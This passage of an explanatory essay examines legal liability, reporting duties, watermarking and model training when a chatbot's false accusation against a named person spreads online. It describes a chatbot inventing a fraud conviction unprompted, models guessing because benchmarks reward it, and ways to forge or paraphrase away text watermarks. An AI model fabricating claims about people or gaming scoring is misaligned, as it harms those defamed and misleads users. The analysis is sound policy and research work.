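Congress removed this problem for platforms with Section 230, but the statute may not protect a developer whose chatbot wrote the falsehood. Monitoring is particularly risky in states that make a speaker liable for foreseeable repetition. Suppose a developer's research found that users post one in 20 of its chatbot's criminal accusations about named people. Reyes's lawyer could use that finding as strong evidence that the company had reason to expect the homeowner's post. A cautious company lawyer might therefore advise against doing the research.

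A developer that stays ignorant of a problem can still be held liable. Courts can treat deliberate avoidance of the truth as actual malice, and a negligence claim can succeed if a careful developer would have discovered the problem. But a claimant will usually find it easier to use a developer's own study than to prove what a study would have found.

American law on child sexual abuse images has a similar gap. It requires online services to report apparent abuse images they learn of but not to search for them, so the companies that search hardest take on the most work.

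Legislators could protect the research itself. American courts generally exclude evidence of later repairs when a claimant offers it to prove negligence, so that companies don't put off making their products safer, but they have often refused to extend that protection to internal investigations. A new law could extend it to general studies of how output spreads, while letting Reyes use anything the developer learned about Reyes in particular. Without that exception, a company could study a victim's case, do nothing, and keep the evidence from the jury.

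### Reporting duties in the EU and California

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The Act presumes a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Serious incidents include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU rules that protect fundamental rights.

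The definition covers harm that an AI system causes "directly or indirectly", so it can include harm that results when people share an output. If a chatbot told a user the wrong dose of a medicine, the user posted it, and a stranger died after taking that dose, the developer would probably have to report the death. A voluntary code of practice accompanying the Act sets a ten-day deadline for reporting deaths and suggests that developers look for incidents in news reports and social media posts. That suggestion is the closest current law comes to requiring developers to monitor output after it leaves the service.

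The Act probably wouldn't help someone like Reyes, because lost work isn't damage to property. If Reyes lived in Munich, a lawyer might argue that falsely reporting a conviction breaches the EU's data-protection rule that personal data must be accurate, and that this rule protects a fundamental right. But that reading could make every false statement about a named person a serious incident. The chatbot in the earlier hypothetical would then produce at least 10,000 reportable incidents a day, more than the AI Office could read.

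California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, covers much less. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations must report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell the authorities within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. These incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law limits to events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage.

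Even a disaster on that scale counts only if it happens in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. If a chatbot made up a story about a bridge collapse, users shared it and 60 people died in the resulting panic, the developer would apparently not have to report the incident under the California law.

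## What watermarks and provenance records can prove

Before anyone argues about fault, the developer could deny that its chatbot ever accused Dana Reyes of anything. People can edit a web page's text in their own browser before taking a screenshot, so a screenshot of a chat is weak proof that it took place. The developer's logs might settle the matter, but Reyes may want evidence that doesn't depend on the defendant's cooperation.

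AI companies now add watermarks and provenance records to much of their output. A watermark is a hidden statistical signal in the text or image itself that software can recognise. A provenance record is signed data attached to a file, describing how someone made it and with what tool. Investigators may need to know whether an AI made something, which company's model it was, which account was used to request it, or who spread it. Each kind of evidence can establish only some of these facts.

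| Evidence | Did an AI make or edit it? | Which company's model? | Which account? | Who spread it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text watermark | Probably, if the passage is long enough | The company whose key fits | No | No |
| Image watermark | Probably | Sometimes | Not usually | No |
| Provenance record | Probably, if it is still attached and valid | Usually | Not usually | No |
| Match with a developer's stored outputs | Yes, for that developer's models | Yes | Often | No |
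| Social network's account records | No | No | No | Yes, or at least which account |

### How a text watermark works

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *A Watermark for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023) showed how to hide a signal in these picks.

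Before each pick, the software runs the previous token through a function with a secret key to divide the vocabulary into a "green" list, which contains a fixed share g of all tokens, and a "red" list. The division looks random, but anyone with the key can reproduce it. The software then raises the score of every green token by a fixed amount. An increase of 2, which the researchers used in their tests, makes each green token about 7.4 times as likely as before, relative to each red one. The increase makes hardly any difference when one word is almost certain, such as "Obama" after "Barack", but when many words would do, the model chooses green ones more often than chance would predict.

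The detector needs the key but not the model. It rebuilds the lists for each position and counts the green tokens. Call that count G, and call the length of the passage in tokens T. A person who knew nothing about the lists would use about gT green tokens, and the detector measures how far the real count exceeds that number:

z = (G − gT) / √(Tg(1 − g))

The denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of chance variation in the count. Suppose g is 0.25 and a 200-token answer contains 90 green tokens. Chance would produce about 50, with a standard deviation of about 6.1, so z is about 6.5. Kirchenbauer and colleagues counted any z above 4 as a detection. Unmarked text should score that high only about three times in 100,000. In one test, with g at 0.5, their detector caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token passages. In most of the passages it missed, the model had little choice of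 tokens, often because it was reproducing human writing almost word for word.

According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), the company's chatbot Claude uses a related method, a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. When "overcast" and "grey" would fit equally well, an ordinary model uses a random number to choose between them. SynthID-Text replaces that random number with one calculated from a secret key and the preceding few words. The method doesn't favour a list of words, and each word is still as likely as before on average, but someone with the key can check whether a passage fits the choices the key would have produced.

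Both methods need many free word choices. Anthropic acknowledges that its signal is weaker in short passages and in factual ones, where only one word may be right.

### What happens when people quote or reword an answer

The large account might quote only the sentence about fraud. Suppose it has 25 tokens, 11 of them green. The green share is 44%, nearly the same as the 45% in the full answer, but z falls to about 2.2, far below the threshold.

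The formula also overstates the strength of evidence from short passages. It assumes that chance variation follows a bell curve, an approximation that *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) describes as typical for large samples. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) found that this test produces more false positives than it should. In the 25-token example, the bell curve gives an unmarked text a 1.4% chance of having at least 11 green tokens, but an exact calculation gives 3.0%. A z above 4 takes at least 15 green tokens, and the exact chance of that is about 21 in 100,000, or seven times the rate the bell curve gives. An expert witness should therefore use the exact calculation for a short quotation.

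If 45% of its tokens are green, a passage needs about 75 tokens, or roughly 55 words, to reach a z of 4. People usually repeat only the most damaging sentence, which removes much of the evidence. A thousand reposts of one 25-token sentence add no evidence, because they all contain the same tokens.

An investigator can combine different passages from one source, though. In the operation OpenAI called "Fish Food", a single prompt produced seven tweets. Seven watermarked tweets of 40 tokens each, with 18 green tokens per tweet, would score only 2.9 individually but 7.7 together. The investigator would need an independent reason to group them, because picking the highest-scoring tweets from a large collection could produce a high combined score by chance.

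A text watermark can survive a screenshot because the signal is in the choice of words, which an investigator can type into the detector. Rewording does more damage. In *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues, 2023), volunteers rewrote watermarked text to try to remove the signal. The detector then needed about 800 tokens on average to detect the watermark, at a false-positive rate of one in 100,000.

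The researchers also had other AI models paraphrase the text. They measured detection by the probability that the detector scores a random marked passage higher than a random unmarked one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. That probability was above 0.999 for untouched text, above 0.85 for paraphrases of about 200 tokens, and above 0.9 for paraphrases of 600. It was above 0.95 when they put 150 marked tokens into a 600-token human document. These results might be good enough for choosing which posts to review, but a detector that ranks one pair in seven incorrectly is poor evidence against a particular defendant.

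Chatbot answers can be difficult to identify even when nobody has changed them. *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models* (Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues, 2023) tested another watermark that changes only the source of randomness. With two ordinary text generators, the watermark was detectable from 35 tokens even after random changes to 40–50% of the text. With a model trained to follow instructions, it was detectable in only about a quarter of the answers, which had a median length of around 100 tokens, because the model had fewer free choices. The models were small by today's standards, so the percentages may not apply to current chatbots, but short answers with few free choices remain difficult to identify.

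### Image watermarks and signed records

A picture has much more room for a signal than a sentence. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google DeepMind's method, in which an encoder adds an invisible watermark to a finished picture and a matching decoder looks for it. The method works with any image generator. The watermark can also carry a small amount of data, which the operator can adapt to different models and uses. The operator has to decide when the decoder should decline to answer.

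*Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text* (Simons, 2026) reports that Google and OpenAI both put SynthID watermarks in their images. *Dream machine* (2026) calls SynthID the closest thing the industry has to a common system for marking media when a model generates it. Sharing a method makes AI images easier to recognise in general, but a watermark identifies the company behind an image only if the hidden data or the detector distinguishes between the companies using the method.

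The main standard for provenance records comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, or C2PA. Its records, called Content Credentials, are signed statements about where a file came from, how it was edited and whether AI was involved. Software ties each record to its file cryptographically, so a checking tool can detect a change to the record or to most parts of the file. Leica's M11-P, released in 2023, was the first consumer camera to add these records, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). Adobe's editing software and many image generators now add them too.

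A valid signature does not prove that media is authentic. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) points out that C2PA's designers did not intend it to determine authenticity, although some of its promoters have implied that it can. A record could correctly state that a particular camera took a photograph at noon even if the photograph showed an actor playing Reyes in handcuffs. The specification also lets creators exclude certain parts of a file from the check, so changes there can go unnoticed.

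Records are also easy to lose by accident, because screenshots, format conversion and most uploads remove them. The homeowner's screenshot would never have had a record from the chatbot's developer, because the homeowner's phone or computer made the image file.

### Matching a post against stored answers

A developer can also search for a disputed passage in its own stored outputs. The 2023 reliability study describes a system that keeps everything a model writes in a database and compares later texts with it. This can work even after heavy paraphrasing, but in the study it was less robust than a watermark when people altered longer passages.

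For Reyes's 25-token quotation, matching against stored conversations would probably work much better than a watermark. The quotation contains too few green tokens for a statistical test, but a sentence that names Reyes, a court and a year may appear in only one stored conversation. A match could also identify an account and a time, which a watermark can't. Anthropic says its text watermark contains nothing that identifies a user, organisation or chat.

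A match does not prove that the model invented the claim. Someone might have seen the screenshot on day three, pasted its text into the chatbot and asked for a summary. The stored summary would then contain the accusation, even though the screenshot came first. To rule this out, the developer would need to compare the dates and read the prompts.

Storing everything reduces users' privacy, and some business contracts forbid it. The EU's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which companies can use to show that they comply with the EU's marking rules, makes such storage optional. Companies that use storage for this purpose must log only outputs, delete the logs when they no longer need them, and give users control over what the company keeps. A developer that follows these rules may have nothing left to search by the time a lawsuit begins.

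### What survives an upload

*Drowning in AI Slop* (Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues, 2026) is the best recent test of whether social networks label AI content. On 21 September 2026, the researchers used ten popular AI tools to make 17 realistic images and videos of a person walking down a street. They posted them from new accounts and checked a day later whether the platforms had added an AI label. Fifteen of the 17 files carried signals that standard tools could read. The last column of the table comes from the researchers' separate collection of 10,722 public posts.

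| Platform | Uploads that received a label | Share of AI labels that viewers see without opening the post's description |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 14 of 17 (82%) | 60% |
| YouTube | 5 of 8 (63%) | 82% |
| TikTok | 10 of 17 (59%) | 100% |
| X | 7 of 17 (41%) | 100% |

The platforms labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Neither TikTok nor YouTube labelled the files from OpenAI's tools, although these carried both a C2PA record and a SynthID watermark. The overall rate was higher than in an earlier 2026 test by the publication Indicator, which Rijsbosch and colleagues cite. In that test, YouTube labelled about half of the uploads, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%. The two tests used different files, which may explain part of the difference.

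The researchers then downloaded their posts to see which signals remained. Most of the original signals were gone, but the ones that Google's and OpenAI's own tools check for had generally survived. Only TikTok consistently added a machine-readable record of its own label to the downloaded file. So when someone saves a labelled video from a network other than TikTok and posts it elsewhere, the second platform may find little evidence that it is AI-generated.

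Labels were less common on posts by real users. The researchers searched for subjects such as war, floods and elections, examined 400 posts by hand and found 43 deepfakes. Only 14 of them, or 33%, had a platform label. With so few examples, the true rate for posts like these could plausibly be between about 20% and 50%. The researchers counted only posts with clear visual signs of AI, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. Across all the deepfakes they found, the median post had 160,000 views.

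None of these systems would have labelled the screenshot about Reyes. Instagram, TikTok and YouTube ask users to disclose realistic AI images, video or audio, though Instagram's rule doesn't cover still images. The screenshot is a real picture of a chatbot's answer on a screen, even though the sentence it shows is false.

### False alarms, forgeries and missing marks

A detector with a false-positive rate of three in 100,000 gives strong evidence when a court has one disputed passage and some other reason to suspect a chatbot. It is less reliable as a filter, because a platform that checked ten million human-written posts a day would wrongly flag about 300.

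Repetition can cause further errors. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the name 30 times will appear to have 30 green tokens. Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each repeated phrase only once. If a platform wrongly labels someone's work as AI-made, that person may find it hard to get the label removed. *Governance of AI-Generated Content* (2026) found only two platforms, Pinterest and Vimeo, that let people appeal such labels.

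Someone might also forge a mark. In the simplest version of the green-list method, an outsider who collects enough output can work out which words are green and write text that passes the test. A forger could use this to make an accusation look like a particular company's output. The EU code requires companies to test whether their systems can resist people who copy or alter marks. A person can also create a misleading mark without forgery by running a genuine photograph through an AI tool. The record would correctly show that AI had processed the file, and the person in the photograph could dismiss it as a fake.

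More often, a genuine mark will mislead people about who wrote something. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that press releases written by people could carry an AI signature after Claude tidied or translated them. Anthropic replies that proofreading usually changes too few words to leave a detectable mark, but accepts that translations carry one because the model chooses every word. If a rival builder wrote a false accusation against Reyes in Spanish and had Claude translate it, the English version would carry Claude's watermark even though a person invented the crime.

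An investigator can conclude very little from a missing mark. Suppose half of a set of 100-token passages come from a chatbot, and the detector catches a quarter of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, roughly as in the 2023 test of the instruction-following model. A flagged passage then has a 96% chance of being the chatbot's, but an unflagged one still has a 43% chance, compared with 50% before the test. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* gives several reasons why a mark might be missing, including a short passage, heavy editing or a file that has lost its record. The text could also come from another company's model, for which Claude's key is useless.

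Even a perfect watermark would leave most of Reyes's case unproved. The watermark would be the same if the conviction were real, so it cannot show that the statement is false. It also cannot show whether the developer took reasonable care or who posted the screenshot. Its main use would be to stop the developer from denying that its model produced the words. Because the watermark links the words to a model and not to a user, a developer such as xAI that wants to blame a user needs its account records more than its watermarks.

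Reyes might also have trouble getting someone to run the test. In December 2026, Anthropic's text detector is available only to organisations such as regulators, police, news organisations, fact-checkers and researchers, and to some businesses that must check their own output. A builder who has lost work is not on that list and might have to persuade a journalist to help or ask a court to order a test. Under the EU code, companies must give anyone who does get access a signed copy of the result on request. The copy includes the time and a short code calculated from the exact content, so that a court can confirm which passage the detector examined.

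### Marking and labelling laws in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that supply generative AI systems to mark synthetic text, images, audio and video so that software can detect them. According to the European Commission, this duty began on 2 August 2026. In June, the European Parliament had adopted a set of amendments called the Digital Omnibus on AI. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) criticises the amendments for mostly buying time. High-risk AI systems now have until December 2027 or August 2028 to meet the Act's main requirements (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*).

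That long delay did not apply to the marking duty. Systems already on the market had a four-month grace period, which ended on 2 December 2026. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today* described the duty as new on that day, but it was new only for those systems.

Article 50 is binding, but the code of practice is voluntary. The code generally requires two layers of marking, a signed record and an invisible watermark. Ordinary text needs only a watermark, because it has no file to hold a record, and very short text is exempt. Uuk reports that the drafters set the threshold at 200 tokens, about 150 words, after discussions with major AI companies. Many chatbot answers about a local builder would fall below that threshold, as would almost every quotation from such an answer.

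Signatories must test whether their marks survive screenshots, compression, cropping, paraphrasing and translation, but they may use their own benchmarks until common ones exist. They have until 2 February 2027 to make their watermark detectors work together, for example through a shared service, so that an investigator doesn't have to try each company's tool.

The European Commission lists Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI as signatories of the code. xAI was not on the list in September 2026. Companies that don't sign must persuade national authorities that their own methods are adequate. The Grok files in the September upload test carried C2PA records, so xAI does use some of the same technology.

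Article 50 also requires businesses and other professional users to disclose deepfakes. They must also disclose AI-written text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. People acting in a purely personal capacity are exempt, so the homeowner would not have to label anything.

EU law is less definite about platforms. The Digital Services Act requires the largest ones to reduce serious risks to society and lists prominent labels on deepfakes as one way to do so. In its election guidelines, the Commission recommends that labels stay on posts when other users share them on the same platform. But *When Is Content "AI-Generated Enough"?* (2026) notes that current labelling systems often depend on uploaders to declare AI content, and someone who wants to deceive others has no reason to do that.

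California's AI Transparency Act took effect on the same day as Article 50, after an amendment delayed it from January. It requires providers of generative AI systems with more than a million monthly users to put hidden disclosures in the images, video and audio those systems produce, and to offer a free detection tool. It doesn't apply to text, so it wouldn't help anyone trace the answer about Reyes.

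From 1 January 2027, the California amendment will also require large platforms to look for standard provenance data and let users see it, and will bar them from knowingly removing it. If platforms comply, far fewer records should disappear during uploads than in the September test. From 2028, camera makers must offer a way to add provenance data to photographs taken with new devices, which would help people prove that a photograph is genuine without relying on others to label fakes.

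China's labelling rules, in force since 1 September 2025, cover more of the parties involved. AI services must add visible labels in many situations, as well as hidden labels in a file's metadata that name the service and give the content a reference number. Platforms must check for the hidden label and warn viewers when content is, or may be, AI-made. Users must declare AI content when they post it, and nobody may maliciously remove or forge a label. A service may supply content without a visible label if the user asks and accepts responsibility for labelling it, but must then keep a log for at least six months. The reference number and log could identify the account behind an image, which the European and Californian marks are not designed to do. They would also make it easier for the Chinese authorities to find the author of a political joke.

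### Do labels change what people believe or share?

Lawmakers who require labels assume that viewers will respond to them. In the Copenhagen experiments described earlier, an "AI-generated" label sharply reduced engagement, but Stanusch and colleagues found no significant difference on TikTok itself. People in an experiment may pay more attention to a label than people scrolling through videos. The Copenhagen experiments also measured engagement, not belief.

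Rijsbosch and colleagues review other experiments, which had mixed results. Several found that labels helped people recognise AI content and resist misinformation. Others found that labels also made people doubt true claims illustrated with AI images, and that misleading AI posts without a label became more believable. Some viewers were still influenced by a video even after being warned that it was a deepfake.

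That second effect is a serious problem when most deepfakes have no label. Suppose platforms labelled a third of deepfakes, and each label halved sharing. If all deepfakes would otherwise have spread equally, total sharing would fall by only a sixth. Even that gain could disappear if viewers started to trust the unlabelled ones more. Labelling more deepfakes would therefore probably do more good than strengthening the warnings on those already labelled.

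A label about origin also doesn't tell viewers whether a claim is true, which is what most of them need to know. It would be useful on a fake photograph of a collapsed bridge, because the photograph persuades people only if they think a camera took it. The screenshot about Reyes already shows that a chatbot wrote the accusation, yet it still got 300,000 views. A note saying that no court has any record of the conviction would help Reyes much more.

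## Should expected spread change what models are trained to produce?

A note denying the conviction would reach many of Reyes's neighbours after the accusation did. Reyes would be better off if the chatbot had answered that it had no information about a conviction. Developers already train models to take care with claims about people. It is harder to decide whether they should train them to take extra care when users are likely to pass an answer on.

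### What the published rules count

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish documents describing how they want their models to behave, and use these documents in training. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) lists factors for Claude to weigh when an answer might do harm, including how likely, severe and reversible the harm is and how many people it affects. Another factor is whether Claude would do the harm itself or help somebody else do it. Anthropic generally treats direct harm as worse than harm that occurs through "the free actions of a third party". It compares a locksmith who breaks into a house with one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar.

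The list does not mention users sharing an answer, and its factors give mixed guidance on Reyes's case. Breadth applies more to the invented bridge collapse, because 300,000 views of that story could mislead 300,000 people, while the same number of views of the fraud claim would mostly harm one builder. A larger audience makes the harm to Reyes more severe, but that audience comes from other people's free choices, which Anthropic, much like New York's courts, counts as a reason to give the harm less weight. The chatbot made the false accusation itself without being asked, and Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does without instructions.

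Anthropic also suggests a method that could take sharing into account. Claude should imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message and choose the best response to all of them, because its decisions are "more like policies than individual choices". Some requests are so dangerous that Claude should decline even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. The same exercise works for honest users who share mistakes. If a chatbot gave 1,000 homeowners a false answer about a builder, and 1% of them posted it, about ten false accusations would appear online. Holmes thought a general probability of repetition was not enough to make a speaker liable, but it is the right kind of information for choosing a policy, because the developer does not need to know which users will post the answer.

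The October 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) gave two examples of mistakes a model might make while trying to help: a wrong medicine dose, and damaging false information about a person that "may get amplified through social media". Its suggested precautions included avoiding factual errors, expressing uncertainty and giving users the information they need to decide for themselves. These precautions apply to mistakes in general, whether or not anyone is likely to share them.

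OpenAI has since updated the Spec more than once and published a reorganised version on 29 October 2026. The commentator Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared it with the old version and found that it no longer had the "execution errors" category, which had contained the social media example. The new categories are manipulation by third parties, failures that originate with the model, and harmful instructions. An invented conviction would belong in the second. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports that minimising harm now includes accounting for the foreseeable consequences of a model's actions. That wording is broad enough to include a repost and resembles the legal test in section 576(c), but it doesn't by itself establish how much weight a likely repost should get.

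Models' actual behaviour also differs from the published rules. OpenAI acknowledges that the models it has released "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (KIberblick, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, 2026). *SpecEval* (2025) introduced software that checks for such differences automatically. It breaks a company's rules into separate statements, writes prompts to test each one, and has AI models judge the answers. Guo and Wolfe's *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (2026) describes OpenAI's own set of tests, released in March 2026. An AI judge can easily tell whether an answer expresses uncertainty, but unless it can search court records, it will have more trouble telling whether a confident statement about a conviction is true.

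### Why models guess

Ordinary training encourages models to guess when they are uncertain, and any training change has to overcome this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares models to students who guess on a hard exam, and gives two explanations for invented facts. A model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones in its training data will produce some false ones for purely statistical reasons. The errors persist because most tests give no credit for admitting uncertainty, so a model that guesses scores better.

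Suppose a test has 100 questions about people's legal records. A model can answer 60 correctly, and its guesses on the other 40 would be right 25% of the time. If the test gives one point for a right answer and nothing otherwise, the model scores 70 by guessing and 60 by answering "I don't know" to those 40. Guessing also produces 30 false statements about people, which don't lower the score. If each wrong answer lost four points, the model would score −50 by guessing and still score 60 by answering "I don't know".

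Kalai and colleagues want to change how existing benchmarks are scored, because those benchmarks dominate the rankings. They doubt that adding more tests for invented facts would be enough. A model could do well on a special test of honesty while every other test still rewarded guessing.

Human preferences create a similar problem. Developers often train models with a second model, called a reward model, that has learned which answers people prefer. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) says that people often favour fluent, confident answers over hedged ones, so the reward model can score a plausible made-up answer higher than an honest "I don't know". This gets worse when another language model grades the answers.

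Some evidence suggests that models could do better. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) cites research in which larger models were reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions. A model is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns an 80% probability are right. The same paper cites a proof that no language model can avoid hallucinating on every possible input. That proof doesn't establish how common hallucinations have to be, so a developer can still try to make them very rare for one kind of claim, such as criminal accusations.

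A question about a local builder is harder than a multiple-choice test, though, because the model has to detect that it has no information, without a short list of answers that includes the right one. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also reports that models systematically overestimate how likely they are to be correct.

### How sure should a model be?

The simplest rule for withholding a claim compares the good a right answer does with the harm a wrong one does. Let p be the probability that the answer is right, b the benefit if it is, and H the harm if it isn't. If declining to answer is worth zero, the expected value of answering is

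pb − (1 − p)H

This is positive only if

p > H / (b + H)

If the benefit of a right answer, b, is 1 and the harm of a wrong one, H, is 4, the model should answer only when it is more than 80% sure. If expected repetition multiplies the harm by five, H becomes 20 and the threshold rises to 20/21, or about 95%. A model can learn the same rule from a test's scoring. If a wrong answer loses four points and a right one gains one, the model scores best by answering only when it is more than 80% sure.

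A higher threshold also withholds true answers. Suppose a model could make 1,000 statements about people's convictions. It assigns a 98% probability of being true to 700 of them, 90% to 200 and 60% to 100, and these estimates are accurate. Raising the threshold from 80% to 95% withholds the 200 statements at 90%, which prevents 20 false accusations but loses 180 true answers. This is worthwhile only if a false accusation does more than nine times as much harm as a true answer does good, so the higher threshold is better at H = 20 but not at H = 4.

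The calculation fails if the model is overconfident. If only 90% of the statements in the top group were true, each would have an expected value of −1.1 at H = 20, but the model would still make all 700. A developer therefore needs to measure the model's calibration on questions about obscure people before relying on any threshold.

Declining also rarely has a value of exactly zero. A chatbot that tells the homeowner how to search the local court's records helps without accusing anyone. If that help is worth 0.3, the threshold at H = 4 rises from 80% to 86%. In the bridge example, declining could be dangerous because someone might drive onto the bridge. If declining does 0.5 of harm, the threshold falls from 80% to 70%. Anthropic similarly tells Claude never to treat an unhelpful response as "an automatically safe choice".

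### How much does repetition multiply the harm?

The fivefold increase is an assumption, but the invented figures for Reyes allow a rough check. Reyes lost $5,000 from the answer itself, $15,000 from the homeowner's post and $80,000 from the large repost. For this check, I again assume that 1% of posts get an audience that large, and I keep H at 4 for an answer that nobody shares.

| Where the answer appears | Chance of a post | Expected loss if false | Increase from sharing | Threshold |
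|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply to an ordinary question | 1% | $5,158 | 1.03 times | 80% |
| Draft of a social media post | 50% | $12,900 | 2.6 times | 91% |
| Public reply from the chatbot's own account | 100% | $20,800 | 4.2 times | 94% |

On these figures, sharing hardly changes the threshold for the homeowner's question. Reyes lost $100,000, but such cases are so rare that they add little to the average. The fivefold increase is about right for a chatbot that publishes its own replies, as Grok's account does on X.

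The table assumes that every false answer costs Reyes a $5,000 job, but many people who ask about a builder hire nobody. If the average private loss were $500, the threshold would fall to about 34% for an ordinary question and stay at 93% for a public reply. It would be intolerable for a chatbot to accuse people of crimes when the accusation had only a 34% chance of being true. People have a claim not to be falsely accused even when the accusation costs them little money, so a developer should probably set a fairly high minimum threshold that doesn't depend on sharing.

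Repetition can also multiply the benefit of a true answer. If a warning about a dishonest builder reaches five times as many customers, b rises to 5 as H rises to 20, and the threshold returns to 80%. Expected spread justifies extra caution only when it multiplies the harm by more than the benefit. That is plausible for an accusation against a private builder, since strangers in other cities gain almost nothing from knowing about it, but much less plausible for news of a contaminated medicine.

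### Sources, caveats and pictures

Besides training a model to withhold uncertain claims, a developer could train it to require a source before it accuses a named person of a crime, which would have prevented the answer about Reyes. But the Munich and Keene cases suggest that the model also has to check that the source supports the claim. A link can make a made-up claim more convincing, and readers who see only a screenshot usually can't easily follow the link.

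Under this rule, a model would withhold some true accusations. Many local court records aren't online, and a victim may know about a crime that no newspaper has reported. Requiring a source also favours people whose misconduct never reached a court. These drawbacks seem acceptable when a model is volunteering a fact about a stranger, but refusing to help victims describe what happened to them would be excessive.

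Sometimes a question already contains the accusation. If a homeowner asks why Reyes went to prison, the model may give a helpful-sounding answer with an invented reason. OpenAI clarified in August 2026 how its models should handle false or unsupported premises (*Model Release Notes*, 2026). Here, the model should first say that it has found no record of a prison sentence, because a reader could take an opening about general fraud penalties as confirmation.

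A developer could also change where the model puts its caveats. Consider these two versions of an uncertain answer:

- "Dana Reyes was convicted of fraud in 2019. Please check this, because I may be wrong."
- "I found no court record showing that Dana Reyes was convicted of fraud."

Someone who quotes only the first sentence of the first version drops the warning, while someone who quotes the second version keeps it unless they deliberately cut the sentence in half. The second version is also better for Reyes even if nobody shares it, because it reports a search and makes no accusation. Adding "may have been" to the first version would preserve the uncertainty when it is quoted but would still put off most customers.

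Moving a caveat has little downside when it replaces a separate warning. The downside grows if the model hedges every sentence, including those it has good reason to believe. Anthropic lists excessive warnings and "wishy-washy" answers among the faults it wants Claude to avoid, and readers who see caveats on everything will probably stop noticing them. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* also describes a preference for confident answers, which could train the caveats out again. The people and models that grade answers would need instructions to reward accurate, specific warnings.

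Pictures need a different approach, because any caveat would have to go in a caption, which is easy to crop out. A model could refuse to make any realistic images of real people, or refuse only those that show them naked, committing a crime or taking part in an event that never happened. In the Grok episode, X's restrictions stopped most images of people in bikinis but not those of people in leotards, so a rule about particular clothes was easy to get around. A rule against sexualising a real person without consent would match the harm better, although it would be harder for software to apply.

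A ban on all realistic depictions would also stop a user from removing a stranger from a holiday photograph or illustrating a biography. For political humour, a model could offer a cartoon, which makes the same point and is less likely to fool anyone. The case for banning sexual images of children doesn't depend on whether anyone shares them, and Anthropic forbids Claude to generate them under any instructions.

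A developer that makes any of these changes should measure both how often its model withholds true information and how often it invents false claims. It could ask the model about 500 people with criminal convictions and 500 without, then count the real convictions it withholds and the false ones it invents. A model that refused every question would invent no convictions, so publishing only the second count would hide how many real ones the model withheld.

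### Four hard cases

A true but damaging report is the easiest of these cases if the developer has properly defined H as only the harm from a wrong answer. Suppose a court convicted a builder of fraud and the model has the court's judgment. The probability that its answer is right might be 99%, which passes even the 95% threshold. The builder will lose work, but that loss doesn't count toward H. If a developer instead trained directly against answers that are negative and likely to spread, the model would learn to avoid reports that the public may need, because negative posts and posts about crime tend to get more reposts.

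Satire doesn't fit this rule, because a joke isn't meant to be right. Anthropic distinguishes sincere assertions from performative ones, which both speakers know are not the model's own view, but somebody who sees a copy later may not know that. For satire, p is better defined as the share of viewers who will recognise the joke. A larger audience then increases enjoyment and confusion by the same proportion, so size alone doesn't change the threshold. The decision depends on whether viewers can still recognise the joke outside the conversation. They probably can if the picture shows two politicians as sumo wrestlers, but probably can't if it is a realistic photograph of one of them accepting an envelope of cash.

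A true accusation against a powerful official has a larger benefit, because voters can act on it. If b is 5 and H is 20, the threshold is 80% again. A false accusation could also mislead voters just before an election, and if that doubled H to 40, the threshold would be 89%. The model can often avoid judging guilt by reporting that a named newspaper has published an allegation and that the official denies it. It then has to be right about what the newspaper printed, which is easier to check, but under the common law naming the newspaper would not by itself excuse repeating the allegation.

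The model can't tell whether a private draft will stay private. A customer may want help with a complaint to a licensing board, or with a diary entry about a builder who took a deposit and disappeared. The customer supplies the facts, and the model can help organise them without adding any. Anthropic doesn't want Claude to help people make defamatory claims about real people, but a customer's honest account is not defamatory merely because it is unflattering. If the customer asks the model to supply facts, the 80% threshold applies. Even if 5% of people who promised to keep a draft private posted it anyway, the threshold would rise only to 82%, based on the figures in the table. Anthropic also argues that part of the responsibility shifts to a user who gives false reasons for a request.

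### The free-speech objection

Critics can object that training a model to avoid answers likely to spread would restrict speech because of its popularity. A developer that changes a widely used model affects everyone who asks it about the same subject, whereas an editor who rejects a story affects only one newspaper, and users often won't know that anything is missing. People with something to hide would gain the most, and they could threaten to sue until developers trained their models to withhold more answers.

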